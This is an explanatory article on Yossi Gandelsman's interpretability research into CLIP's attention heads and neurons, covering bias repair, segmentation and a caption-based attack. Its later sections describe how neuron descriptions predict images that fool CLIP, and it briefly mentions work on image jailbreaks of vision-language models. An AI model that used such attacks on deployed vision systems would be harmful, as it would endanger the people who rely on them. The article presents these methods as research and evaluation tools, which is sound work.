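# Yossi Gandelsman on what interpretability can achieve for vision models

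## What does Gandelsman say interpretability is for?

Yossi Gandelsman is a computer vision researcher who works on mechanistic interpretability, which examines a neural network's internal parts to learn how it computes its output. Most of that field now concerns language models, but Gandelsman has worked mainly on networks that process images. Two of his papers break down CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and describe its parts in ordinary English phrases. He argues that this knowledge should be useful in practice, because someone who knows what a part of a network does can switch it off when it causes errors or put it to a use its designers never planned.

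Gandelsman earned a master's degree at the Weizmann Institute under Michal Irani and a PhD at UC Berkeley under Alexei Efros. He has also worked at Google Research, Meta, Adobe and the research lab Transluce. On his website, he describes himself as a research scientist at Reve, an image-generation company, and an incoming assistant professor at TTIC, a graduate institute for computer science in Chicago, from September 2026. TTIC's faculty page, *Dr. Yossi Gandelsman*, gives the same starting season. TTIC welcomed five new faculty members in October 2026, presumably including him.

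There seems to be no public talk recording, podcast or interview in which Gandelsman sets out his general views, so this section draws on talk abstracts, research papers and a workshop proposal. Only the talk abstracts are his alone. He wrote the papers with colleagues, and the proposal has eight organizers.

### CLIP and the vision transformer

OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021. It has two halves, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, which is simply a long list of numbers (768 of them in one common version). Because the two kinds of vector have the same length, a computer can compare a picture directly with a sentence. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them. For an image vector v and a text vector w, this is

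sim(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖),

which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The encoders learn from batches of images paired with captions. Training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers its similarity to every other caption in the batch, so pictures of dogs end up near sentences about dogs in a shared image-text space. Gandelsman's CLIP work depends on being able to label directions in this space with words, which is possible because the space represents sentences as well as images.

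CLIP can also classify images without labelled examples of the categories, which is called zero-shot classification. To sort photographs by dog breed, for example, a user writes "An image of a Chihuahua" and a similar sentence for every other breed, runs the sentences through the text encoder, and picks the one whose vector is most similar to the photograph's. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt measured an accuracy of about 75% for a mid-sized version of CLIP on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories.

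The image encoders that Gandelsman studies are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector. It adds one extra vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image. The network updates all of these vectors layer by layer, then discards all but the class token, which it maps into the shared space. Information about an image therefore affects CLIP's final representation only if it reaches the class token.

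Each layer contains two kinds of machinery:

- Attention heads move information between patches. To update the class token, a head assigns every position in the image a weight, with the weights summing to 1. It multiplies each position's vector by a fixed matrix, and adds the weighted total to the class token. A layer has several heads working side by side; the last four layers of the mid-sized CLIP have 64 between them.
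- Neurons sit in the MLP layers, which process each patch separately. A neuron reads a patch's vector and computes a single number, its activation. It then adds a fixed vector to the patch, scaled by that number. If the activation is high, the neuron is responding strongly to whatever is in the patch.

Attention heads and neurons add to the vectors they work on without overwriting them. The final image vector is therefore a sum (setting aside a rescaling step that the papers treat separately), and a researcher can examine what each part contributed. The 2023 paper does this for attention heads, giving each one a short list of descriptive texts. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, extended the approach to neurons, which influence the final vector mostly through later attention heads.

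### The case in the 2025 talk

Gandelsman gives his fullest account of what interpretability is good for in the abstract of a talk, *Interpreting the Inner Workings of Vision Models* (Gandelsman, 2025). He gave the talk at the University of Pennsylvania on February 5, 2025, and had already given it in Israel with the same abstract, at the Weizmann Institute on January 16 and at the Technion on January 21.

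He claims that interpretation can detect "model bugs", which are flaws in what a network has learned rather than errors in its code. His main example is the spurious correlation, where a model relies on something that often appears with an object but isn't part of what defines it. Photographs of waterbirds usually have water in them, so a model may treat the water as evidence for the bird and then misclassify a duck standing in a field. An accuracy score can hide this if the test photographs contain the same correlation as the training ones, but looking inside the model offers another way to notice it.

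Gandelsman also claims that the same knowledge can improve a finished model "without any additional training". The usual way to fix a fault is to gather better data and retrain the model, which costs money and may introduce new faults. If a researcher can find the parts of CLIP that carry information about the background, removing their contribution is much cheaper. His other example is image captioners, which sometimes hallucinate, or mention objects that are not in the picture. This example matches a paper on his publication list, written with Nick Jiang, Anish Kachinthaya and Suzie Petryk, about editing the internal representations of vision-language models.

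The claim about new capabilities goes further than fixing faults. The examples come from models that generate images. Diffusion models make a picture by removing noise step by step, and Gandelsman says that understanding their representations led to new ways of editing a person's identity in an image. For GANs, an older family of generators, he says it improved inversion, which means finding the internal code that makes the generator reproduce a given photograph. These examples seem to come from two papers whose first author was Amil Dravid, then, like Gandelsman, a student of Efros's at Berkeley. One examines the weights of customized diffusion models. The other, *Rosetta Neurons*, looks for units that different vision models share, which the talk also covers.

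In the abstract, Gandelsman also promised to show how a model's representations can adapt to new images at test time without extra supervision. This is a practical benefit, but it doesn't obviously require understanding the model's parts, so it fits less well under interpretation than other work in the abstract. The talk seems to have covered most of his research, and the common theme is getting more out of existing networks.

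For future work, Gandelsman named better interpretation techniques and two applications, "continual model correction and scientific discovery". He defines neither application in the abstract. Continual correction presumably means repairing a model as its errors are found, instead of retraining it periodically. Scientific discovery could mean studying the networks to learn about vision and learning in general, or it could mean using a network to find something about the world that people had not noticed in the data. His published case for the usefulness of interpretability rests on the more modest aims of finding faults, fixing them and building tools.

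### The workshop proposal

Gandelsman and seven co-organizers made a broader argument, more related to safety, in their proposal for a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at CVPR 2025, one of the main computer vision conferences. They posted the proposal on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. It lists Tamar Rott Shaham, then a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, as primary organizer and Gandelsman as secondary organizer. The other six came from Oxford, Adobe, MIT, Northeastern and Berkeley. The conference's listing for the workshop, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, has the same eight names. Gandelsman put his name to the proposal, but it is impossible to tell which sentences he wrote.

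The organizers complain that interpretability research is shifting towards language models and leaving a gap in the understanding of vision. Their bibliography includes earlier work on vision, such as a well-known 2014 paper on visualizing image networks and a 2017 method for working out what individual units detect, and they do not say that vision was always neglected. Their evidence for the gap is mostly about the research community. Interpretability workshops at machine learning conferences are popular but deal mainly with language, and the organizers knew of no earlier workshop on mechanistic interpretability at a vision conference.

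They believe the explanation is that research on language has traditionally had close ties to safety, and companies that build large language models routinely deal with safety problems, so people who worry about safety went into language research. The organizers think this division makes less and less sense, because developers now build vision into large models and ship them in many products. They point to healthcare, autonomous driving and security as areas where people need to know why a model made its decision. This seems a reasonable argument for studying vision models in some way, but it favors mechanistic interpretability in particular only if the older methods fall short.

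On that point the organizers distinguish their approach from what they call traditional explainable AI. A typical traditional tool is a heatmap that highlights the regions of a photograph that mattered most to the output. Gandelsman and colleagues made a similar criticism in 2023, arguing that a heatmap can show which parts of an image a model relied on, but not the effect of an attribute like size or shape, which has no location. The organizers describe mechanistic work as studying what the internal representations encode, what algorithm the network runs, and what internal change would alter its behavior in general. The last question connects the proposal to Gandelsman's talk because it is the one that leads to repairs.

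The proposal addresses safety most directly in its part on ethics, where the organizers hope that interpretability will let people "audit models for unsafe behavior like bias and hallucination." Such an audit is more demanding than the bug-finding in Gandelsman's talk. A researcher looking for one spurious cue needs to understand only the parts of the model that carry it, but certifying that a model is free of bias would require some assurance that the unexplained parts contain nothing important. The proposal does not discuss this difference.

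The organizers also make an economic argument. Training large models from scratch is becoming more expensive, and they suggest that researchers could take mechanisms from existing models and reuse them for new visual tasks. This is close to Gandelsman's claim about unlocking capabilities, and it explains why he so strongly emphasizes avoiding further training.

Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, recommended that the organizers apply for funding and gave them a small amount for things like dinners. He described mechanistic interpretability as "an impactful field of safety". The abstract of Gandelsman's talk presents bugs and hallucinations as the problems and a better model as the goal, without using the word "safety".

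A follow-up workshop, *How Do Vision Models Work?*, took place at CVPR in June 2026, with Rott Shaham and Dravid (2026) named on the conference listing. Its description widens the subject from mechanisms to the general scientific study of how vision models learn, represent and reason. Gandelsman's own interests have also widened to include language. TTIC describes his focus as natural language processing and computer vision, and one of his recent papers is about why large language models go wrong when asked to repeat a single word.

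### Repair and deception

Gandelsman, Efros and Jacob Steinhardt end the abstracts of their two CLIP papers by naming different uses for interpretability. In 2023 they concluded that a scalable understanding of transformers is possible and can be used to "repair and improve models." A year later they wrote that automated interpretation of neurons is useful "for model deception and for introducing new model capabilities."

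"Deception" here means people misleading the model, though in discussions of AI safety it usually means a model misleading people. The 2024 paper finds that a single neuron in CLIP often responds to several unrelated concepts, and an attacker who knows which concepts share neurons can exploit the overlap. In the paper's example, the word "elephant" is associated with "dog" in CLIP, so the attacker asks an image generator for a picture containing a cat and something elephant-like, and CLIP may then classify the cat as a dog. The attacker doesn't tamper with individual pixels, and the picture looks normal to a person, apart from its slightly strange choice of subject.

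The authors present this as a benefit, but they acknowledge the danger. Someone could mass-produce misleading images to attack systems that depend on neural networks, and one of the authors' own examples makes a model confuse a stop sign with a yield sign. They respond that defenders can use the method too. A developer could generate the images first and then train the model on them, so that it stops making the mistake. The 2024 paper does not test this defence, though the authors say they plan to.

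They also build attacks to test whether they have understood the model, and this reason reveals more about Gandelsman's general outlook. A plausible description of a neuron is easy to write but hard to verify. If the description is accurate, an attacker should be able to use it to predict which pictures will fool the model. If it is wrong, those pictures should fool the model only about as often as pictures based on randomly chosen neurons. They therefore propose using attacks to help evaluate interpretability methods, since better understanding should produce better attacks. Repairing a model can serve as a test in the same way. On this view, practical uses are partly a benefit of understanding a model and partly evidence that the understanding is correct.

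So the two abstracts differ less than the words "repair" and "deception" suggest. The introduction to the 2024 paper still presents interpretability as a way to discover and overcome a model's limitations, and Gandelsman's summary of his work in the talk some months later returned to bugs and improvements and left out deception. The workshop proposal is more one-sided. It cites the 2024 paper, but its organizers write that they see no specific ethical considerations and expect interpretability to solve many of the field's existing ones. That is fair for a day of talks, but it leaves out the risk that Gandelsman and his co-authors had described in print.

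He has continued to work on attacks. He and four co-authors published a paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, on using images to jailbreak vision-language models. Jailbreaking a model means getting it to do what its developers trained it to refuse.

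## How can words describe the inside of a vision model?

To repair or fool CLIP, researchers first have to find out what its parts do. Gandelsman and his co-authors work out what a part adds to the final image vector, then search for texts whose vectors account for that addition. CLIP's text encoder produces the text vectors, so the method needs no extra training.

### Splitting the image vector into a sum

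The class token's final value is its starting value plus everything the layers add to it. A fixed matrix, P, then maps that value into the shared image-text space. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding up the products, so

image vector = P z₀ + Σ P aₗ + Σ P mₗ,

where z₀ is the class token's starting value, aₗ is what the attention heads in layer l add to it, and mₗ is what the neurons in layer l add.

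Each term in the two sums is a direct effect. An early layer can also affect the result indirectly, by changing the vectors that later layers take as input, but the formula includes that influence in the later layers' output. The rescaling step slightly complicates this because the amount of rescaling depends on the whole vector. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore run the model on an image, record the scaling factors and treat them as fixed numbers for that image.

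To see which terms matter, they used mean-ablation, which replaces a term with its average over many images. This removes only what varies between images. Mean-ablating all the MLP layers at once lowered the mid-sized CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.25% to 74.12%. A larger version lost 1.7 points and a smaller one 3.2. They then ablated the attention layers, starting from the first, and accuracy barely changed until they reached the last four.

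The other layers are still necessary, because the last four attention layers depend on the vectors that the earlier ones compute. But nearly all the information that distinguishes one image from another enters the class token in those last four layers, so the researchers could focus on the 64 heads in them.

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, ran a harsher version of this test on a CLIP of the same size. They deleted the direct effects of everything except the attention heads, instead of replacing them with averages, and used ten datasets other than ImageNet. Accuracy averaged 62% with the heads alone and 70% with the full model. The heads still account for most of the performance, but accuracy fell more than it did on ImageNet.

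An attention layer's output is itself a sum, over its heads and over the positions in the image. The contribution of position i through head h in layer l is

c(i, l, h) = P · (attention weight) · (head's matrix) · (vector at position i).

Adding these terms over all positions gives the contribution of one head, and adding them over all heads gives the contribution of one patch, which is useful for locating objects. Both sums are vectors in the shared space, and their dot product with a text's vector measures how far that head or patch pushes the image towards the text.

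### How TEXTSPAN chooses its texts

A head that adds the same vector to every photograph says nothing about any of them, so the descriptions should capture how the head's output varies from one image to the next. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, but these directions come without names. The 2023 paper introduced an algorithm, TEXTSPAN, that considers only directions belonging to texts in a prepared pool. No formula gives the best set of texts, so TEXTSPAN picks them one at a time:

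1. Run many images through the model and record the head's output for each.
2. For every text in the pool, take the dot product of its vector with each output, and compute the variance of the results.
3. Add the text with the highest variance to the list.
4. Remove that text's direction from all the outputs and from all the remaining text vectors.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the list is long enough.

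Before the first round, the algorithm also strips from each text vector any component that lies outside the space of the head's outputs.

In an invented two-dimensional example, a head produces the outputs (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) for four images. Their average is zero. The pool has three texts: "red" at (1, 0), "crimson" at (0.8, 0.6) and "night" at (0, 1).

The dot products for "red" are 3, −3, 0 and 0, so its variance is (9 + 9) / 4 = 4.5. For "crimson" they are 2.4, −2.4, 0.6 and −0.6, so its variance is 3.06. TEXTSPAN chooses "red" and removes the horizontal direction from everything.

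| Text | Variance in round 1 | Vector after removing "red" | Variance in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 4.5 | (chosen) | (chosen) |
| crimson | 3.06 | (0, 0.6) | 0.18 |
| night | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0.5 |

"Night" comes second, although "crimson" scored six times as high in the first round. Most of the score for "crimson" came from its overlap with "red". Without step 4, the list would fill up with near-synonyms.

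The example also shows that variance doesn't depend on sign. The first image lies far along the "red" direction and the second lies equally far the opposite way, and both add to the variance that favors choosing the text. Each text on the list therefore names a scale along which the head separates images. A reader has to check the dot product to know which end of the scale an image is at.

Basile and colleagues proved that TEXTSPAN is nearly the same as simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm that signal-processing researchers published in 2006. The older algorithm scores candidates by the sum of the absolute dot products instead of the variance, and it doesn't trim the pool first. Without those two differences, both algorithms choose the same texts in the same order.

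### What the heads turned out to do

The pool contained 3,498 sentences. Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for short, general descriptions that could fit many kinds of image, then asked for more examples of the patterns they had found, such as colors and letters. This gave the algorithm more specific descriptions to choose from, but it also means the pool partly reflects what the researchers had already noticed. TEXTSPAN can't identify a property that no sentence in the pool mentions.

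For some heads in the last four layers, the top texts were clearly about one property:

| Role | Head | Some of its top texts |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Layer 22, head 1 | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
| Color | Layer 22, head 11 | "A charcoal gray color", "Image with a red color" |
| Counting | Layer 23, head 10 | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" |
| Location | Layer 21, head 11 | "Picture taken in Cyprus", "Photo captured in the Arizona desert" |

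Another head's top five texts all describe photos containing a particular letter of the alphabet. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that later work also found letter-reading heads in CLIP's late layers. Not every head has such a clear theme.

The researchers chose the role names themselves. As *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) points out, TEXTSPAN links a head to a list of texts but doesn't assign it a concept, so somebody has to read the list and decide what the texts have in common. That paper proposes a score for how well a head's texts match the concept assigned to it.

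The choice of name matters for the counting head because "counting" describes only part of what it seems to respond to. Some of its texts are about how many people or things a picture contains, and others are about pictures of numerals. There is some evidence for both. When Gandelsman and colleagues used this head alone to search for images similar to a picture of two objects, the search returned other pictures of two objects. Basile and colleagues, who call it a "numbers" head, found it highly active on two datasets of digits, one handwritten and one photographed from house numbers.

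In the 2023 paper, the researchers checked the lists more generally by retrieving the images that scored highest for each head's top text. The images mostly matched the text. For a numerical test, the researchers replaced each head's output with its projection onto the directions of its chosen texts, which discarded everything the texts could not express. They also mean-ablated the MLP layers and the earlier attention layers. With 60 texts per head, the model's accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% originally.

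This is less impressive than it sounds, because a head's outputs don't fill the 768-dimensional space. Basile and colleagues explain that a head computes in a much smaller space, and a fixed matrix then expands the result to the model's full width. In the mid-sized CLIP, the smaller space has 64 dimensions, so 60 different directions can cover most of it, whatever texts they come from.

At every list length from 10 to 60 texts, the pool of ChatGPT sentences preserved more accuracy than the pools of common English words or random vectors. A much larger pool, with nearly 29,000 sentences based on the ImageNet classes, preserved even more when the lists were short, but its advantage had almost disappeared by 60 texts.

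Five texts can summarize some heads fairly completely but others poorly. Basile and colleagues looked for texts that describe only each head's first principal component, the direction in which its output varies most. For the letters head, this gave almost the same kind of descriptions as TEXTSPAN gave for the whole output. For other heads, the two methods gave quite different lists, which suggests that those heads' roles are spread over several directions.

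The idea also works outside CLIP if the model has vectors for words in the right space. A language model has one for every word or word fragment it can produce, which it uses to choose its next output. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) used these vectors as the pool for Mistral-7B, a language model, and found heads for months, nationalities, numbers and politics. They then reversed the sign of the output of the heads most closely tied to country names. Reversing eight heads, under 1% of the total, made the model noticeably worse at questions whose answer was a country, while its other answers declined more slowly. Reversing randomly chosen heads had no significant effect. This is stronger evidence for a label than a plausible list of words, because the label predicted which answers would suffer most.

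### Why neurons needed another method

Neurons are harder to describe than heads, partly because there are so many of them. The 2024 paper mainly studies a smaller CLIP with 12 layers, each with about 3,000 neurons. Reading a list of texts for every neuron and naming its role by hand would take far too long.

The more basic problem is finding an effect to describe. Gandelsman and colleagues had already shown that the direct effects of the MLP layers are nearly constant from one image to the next. A neuron's activity on an ordinary patch has no direct effect, because the model discards every vector except the class token's.

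The alternative is to ablate a neuron, run the rest of the model and see how the output changes. This measures what the 2024 paper calls the indirect effect. But CLIP stores most information redundantly, so if one neuron for snow is ablated, others make up for it. Later layers can also compensate for damage to earlier ones, which researchers call self-repair. A neuron could therefore carry useful information and still seem unimportant in this test.

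Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measure something in between. A neuron writes to a patch's vector, and attention heads in later layers carry part of what it wrote to the class token. They call the total that arrives by this route the second-order effect. For one neuron and one image I, it is

φ(I) = Σ [pᵢ(I) · aᵢ(I)] · [P W w],

summed over every position i in the image and every attention head in the later layers. Here pᵢ is the neuron's activation at position i, and aᵢ is the weight that the head gives to that position. The vector w is what the neuron adds to a patch per unit of activation, W is the head's fixed matrix, and P again maps the result into the shared space.

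The first bracket is a number that depends on the image. If the neuron has an activation of 2 on some patch and a head gives that patch a weight of 0.3, the neuron adds 0.6 times P W w to the image vector through that head. The second bracket is the same for every image, so a researcher can compute it once from the model's weights.

The formula treats the attention weights as fixed, although a neuron can influence them. It also leaves out the effects a neuron has through other neurons.

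### From a neuron to a direction

The researchers compared the two kinds of effect for layer 9 of the smaller CLIP. Mean-ablating all the second-order effects of the layer's neurons reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%, while mean-ablating the indirect effects left it at 52.3%. Ablating the indirect effects does less damage, even though they are supposed to include every route to the output, because the later layers run on the altered vectors and can partly compensate. They can't do this when the second-order effects are subtracted from the final vector.

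The second-order effects were largest in layers 8 to 10, close to the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Each neuron matters for less than 2% of images. To show this, the researchers replaced each neuron's effect with its average on all images except those where the effect was large, and accuracy hardly changed. When they did this only on the 100 images where the effect was largest, accuracy dropped significantly.

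A neuron's effect could in principle point in a different direction for every image, because each head has its own matrix and the heads' weights vary. In practice a single direction r gives a good approximation:

φ(I) ≈ x(I) · r + b,

where x(I) is a number that depends on the image and b is the neuron's average effect. The researchers set r to the first principal component of the neuron's largest effects. Replacing every neuron in a layer with this approximation had a negligible impact on accuracy.

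In layer 9, the first component explains 48.2% of the variance in the second-order effects, compared with 11.0% for the indirect effects. About half of the variation in the second-order effects therefore lies outside that component. Dropping this remainder makes little difference to accuracy, so most of it presumably has little to do with telling ImageNet's categories apart, though it could matter for some other task.

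### From a direction to words

A head needs a list of texts that covers a range of outputs, but a neuron now has a single vector, r, and the task is to build that vector out of text vectors:

r ≈ γ₁ t₁ + γ₂ t₂ + … + γₘ tₘ,

where each t is the vector of a text from the pool and each γ is a positive or negative number. A method called orthogonal matching pursuit picks the texts, adding one at a time and readjusting the weights as it goes. It is the single-vector relative of the algorithm that TEXTSPAN resembles. The sum is sparse, which means that it uses only a few of the texts available. Gandelsman and colleagues tried between 4 and 128 texts per neuron, from pools of up to 30,000 common English words or about 28,000 image descriptions.

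Some of the results are easy to interpret. The top words for one neuron in layer 9 are "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", which all suggest winter ("closings" presumably refers to schools and roads). Another neuron has "refreshments", "gelatin", "sour" and "cosmopolitan", which is probably the cocktail. A third has "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images that affect it most include both boats and cars. Many neurons combine concepts in this way, and the concepts often have less in common than boats and cars do.

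Negative weights are harder to interpret. One neuron has positive weights for "woodworking", "cedar" and "heirloom" and a negative weight for "swelling". Taken literally, the negative weight means the neuron pushes images away from the text "swelling" when it is active. But the algorithm only optimizes for a close match to r, so it may include a word just to cancel an unwanted part of what the other words contribute.

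As with the heads, the researchers tested the descriptions by putting them back into the model. For every neuron in a layer, they replaced r with the weighted sum of texts, then measured accuracy on a tenth of ImageNet's validation images. With 128 texts per neuron, accuracy came close to the original. Full image descriptions did better than single words when there were few texts per neuron, but the gap disappeared as the number of texts grew.

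This test supports the long sums, but a person would normally read only the first few words. A weighted sum of 128 vectors chosen from thousands can fit a direction well even if many of the texts have nothing to do with what activates the neuron. The better evidence for the short descriptions is that they match the objects in the ten images where each neuron's effect is largest, although the paper gives only examples of this and doesn't score the matches.

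### Splitting neurons by head

Gandelsman later extended the decomposition with Edmund Bu of UC San Diego. A neuron's second-order effect is the sum of its contributions through all the later heads. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) argue that this sum combines several paths that may carry different concepts, and they treat each neuron-head pair as a separate unit.

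Bu and Gandelsman worked on a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet, an older kind of network than the vision transformer. A ResNet also adds each layer's output to what came before, but it then sets all negative values to zero, so the final vector is not a simple sum over layers. This problem doesn't arise at the end of the network, where CLIP's ResNet has a single attention layer, so they could apply the method to the last block of neurons and the attention heads that read from it.

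Approximating each neuron in this model with a single direction reduced ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, and using four directions per neuron raised it only to 70.0%. Using one direction for each neuron-head pair kept the full 70.7%. There are far more pairs than neurons, but relatively few of them matter, and mean-ablating the least important 80% reduced accuracy by only about 5%.

Some pairs are also more specific than the neurons they belong to. One neuron responds most strongly to butterflies, and its top words are "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". Its largest contributions through one head come from pictures of clothing with butterflies on it. The words for that pair are "butterfly", "roses" (with a negative weight) and "grizzlies". None of these refers to clothing, so the pictures were needed to see what the pair responds to.

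## What practical gains has this understanding produced?

Gandelsman and his co-authors have used their methods to correct a biased classifier, outline objects in photographs, find images that fool CLIP, and remove invented objects from captions. Some of these results required descriptions in words, while others needed only a class name or no words at all.

### Repairing a biased classifier

Gandelsman and colleagues tested repair on Waterbirds, a dataset built to contain a spurious cue, the background. Other researchers made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, so waterbirds and landbirds both appear on water and on land. To measure how far a model relies on the background, researchers compute its accuracy for each of the four combinations of bird and background and report the lowest, called the worst-group accuracy. The mid-sized CLIP did worst on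 landbirds over water, classifying only 47.7% correctly, when guessing between the two classes would get about half right.

The researchers labelled each head's role by hand from its TEXTSPAN list, then mean-ablated the direct effects of every head labelled as being about location. Some of these heads have texts that name places. Others are about types of scene, presumably including one whose top texts are "Urban park greenery" and "Tranquil boating on a lake". This raised worst-group accuracy to 72.9% without any training.

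They also ablated ten random heads in each of five trials, and the best trial reached 57.7%. Removing random heads can therefore gain ten points with some luck, and choosing heads by their descriptions gained another fifteen.

The results for all three sizes of CLIP, before and after the repair, show where the gains came from (accuracy in percent):

| Group | Small (ViT-B) | Mid-sized (ViT-L) | Large (ViT-H) |
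|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbirds on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbirds on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Landbirds on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |
| All images | 76.7 → 83.8 | 73.1 → 84.2 | 77.0 → 84.1 |

The repair lowered every model's accuracy on images of waterbirds on water by 1 to 7.5 points, because the background had been helping the model classify them. But overall accuracy rose by at least 7 points in each model.

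The repair raised the large model's worst-group accuracy only from 37.2% to 43.3%. This model misses 30% of waterbirds even when they are on water, so it seems to have a general tendency to answer "landbird", which removing the background can't fix. The repair did make it less dependent on the background. Its accuracy was 25 points higher for landbirds on land than for landbirds on water before the repair, and 10 points higher afterwards. The equivalent gap for waterbirds fell from 33 points to 19.

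The researchers chose the heads using only the text descriptions, but they already knew that the background was the problem. The experiment therefore supports Gandelsman's claim that interpretation can help fix a fault, but not his claim that it can detect one. The researchers also didn't compare the hand-labelled heads with heads chosen by ablating each one and seeing whether accuracy improves, which would need labelled images but no descriptions.

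The head labels also let people search for images that are similar in one respect, such as color, but Gandelsman and colleagues do not measure how well this works.

### Outlining objects

Segmentation means marking which pixels of an image belong to an object. The usual score is intersection over union:

IoU = (area in both the predicted and the true outline) / (area in either of them).

If an object covers 100 patches and a model marks 100 patches, 60 of them correctly, the intersection is 60, the union is 140 and the IoU is 43%. IoU is a strict measure because both missed patches and wrongly marked ones lower it. The mean IoU, or mIoU, averages these scores.

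Gandelsman and colleagues used the contributions of individual image patches to outline objects roughly, although CLIP was never trained on outlines. They made a heatmap by taking the dot product of each patch's contribution with the vector for a text like "An image of a Chihuahua". They then subtracted the average heatmap for all the ImageNet classes and counted every patch above a threshold as part of the object.

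They tested this on ImageNet-segmentation, which has 4,276 images with hand-drawn outlines. The patch method scored 54.5 mIoU. The best earlier method for extracting heatmaps from CLIP, published by Hila Chefer and colleagues in 2021, scored 47.5.

In 2024, Gandelsman and colleagues built a second segmenter from neurons. They took the 200 neurons whose directions matched the class name most strongly, positively or negatively, and averaged their activations on each patch. The segmenter scored 59.0 mIoU, compared with 58.1 for the patch method. The gain is small, but in the examples the neuron method covers more of the object, while the patch method tends to highlight its most distinctive parts.

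The scores in the two papers are not directly comparable. The same patch method scored 54.5 in the first and 58.1 in the second, presumably because the researchers ran it on different versions of CLIP. The second set of scores comes from the smaller ViT-B-32.

Neither segmenter uses TEXTSPAN or the descriptions of heads or neurons. The only text either needs is the class name, which the user supplies. Both rely on the decomposition, which makes it possible to compare a patch or a neuron with a text. Good segmentation scores are therefore evidence that the decomposition is sound, but not that "shape" or "counting" is the right name for a head.

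Image generators now segment images better than the patch method does, though their developers didn't train them to segment either. To draw a dog on a sofa, a generator has to determine which areas are dog and which are sofa, and researchers can read this from its internal vectors. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) did this in *ConceptAttention* with a generator called Flux. Like Gandelsman, they compared the output of attention layers at each patch with a vector for a word. They reached 71.0 mIoU on ImageNet-segmentation, compared with 54.5 for the patch method. On photographs with several kinds of object, the scores were 51.4 and 38.1.

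In August 2026, *MAVISEG* (Chakraborty, Che and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison of training-free methods on six datasets, where the task was to assign each location to one of many classes. The patch method had the highest mIoU of the three CLIP methods on every dataset, and on ADE20K and Cityscapes it also beat the original form of *ConceptAttention*. But the best generator-based results, which used refinements proposed in *MAVISEG*, beat the patch method by 5 to 14 points on every dataset. Chakraborty and colleagues think CLIP itself limits the patch method, because its patches represent the right meanings but locate them imprecisely.

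Research on CLIP continues with *TraceCLIP* (2026), which also uses what each patch contributes to the class token. A good method matters a lot in its benchmarks, where a small CLIP without one averages only 12.6 mIoU over five datasets.

These results don't show how the methods compare with models trained specifically to segment images. Helbling and colleagues left out the best-known one, Segment Anything, because it was trained on a large dataset, though that would be a reason to use it for someone who just wants accurate outlines.

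### Predicting which images will fool CLIP

The attack in the 2024 paper exploits concepts that share neurons, such as "elephant" and "dog". To find such overlaps, Gandelsman and colleagues pooled the words describing the neurons that matter most for telling two classes apart. Words with a large total weight are candidates for misleading CLIP. A language model combined these words with the name of the true class in short captions, and an image generator made images from the captions. The researchers then discarded by hand any image that contained the wrong class or lacked the true one.

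They compared this with three baselines. The first used random neurons, and the second used descriptions based on the neurons' indirect effects. The third ignored neurons and simply took the words whose vectors best matched the difference between the two classes. The results, averaged over three runs, are the number of images per 100 that CLIP misclassified:

| True class → CLIP's answer | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
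|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The success rates are mostly low, but CLIP had only two classes to choose from and almost never confuses a ship with a truck. The method beat every baseline on all five pairs. The result for birds and frogs is the weakest because scores varied so much between runs that a lead of three images could be chance.

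The neuron descriptions were clearly responsible for these results. The "similar words" baseline also uses CLIP's text vectors, so the difference between the last two columns measures what the neurons add. For the ships and trucks, the neurons accounted for the entire effect. Heatmaps of the misclassified images also support this explanation, because the objects that contributed most to the wrong answer were those the neurons' words had suggested.

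Based on this experiment, the authors propose using attacks to test interpretability methods. They point out that their attack involves no optimization and little computing power. The lack of optimization matters because an attacker can adjust an image thousands of times until CLIP gets it wrong without understanding anything about CLIP. An attacker who writes a caption and gets the predicted mistake has probably learned something true about the model.

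The attack has some weaknesses as a measuring tool. It can fail even when the description of a neuron is right, because the language model may leave out the important words or the image generator may not draw them. The researchers expect their success rate to rise as language and image models improve, even without a better understanding of CLIP, so a fair comparison has to keep those models fixed. They also pooled words from 100 neurons, so a success doesn't confirm the description of any particular neuron. Finally, they suggest that neurons may interfere with each other. For example, a neuron that writes towards "dog" might stay inactive while another writes towards "frog".

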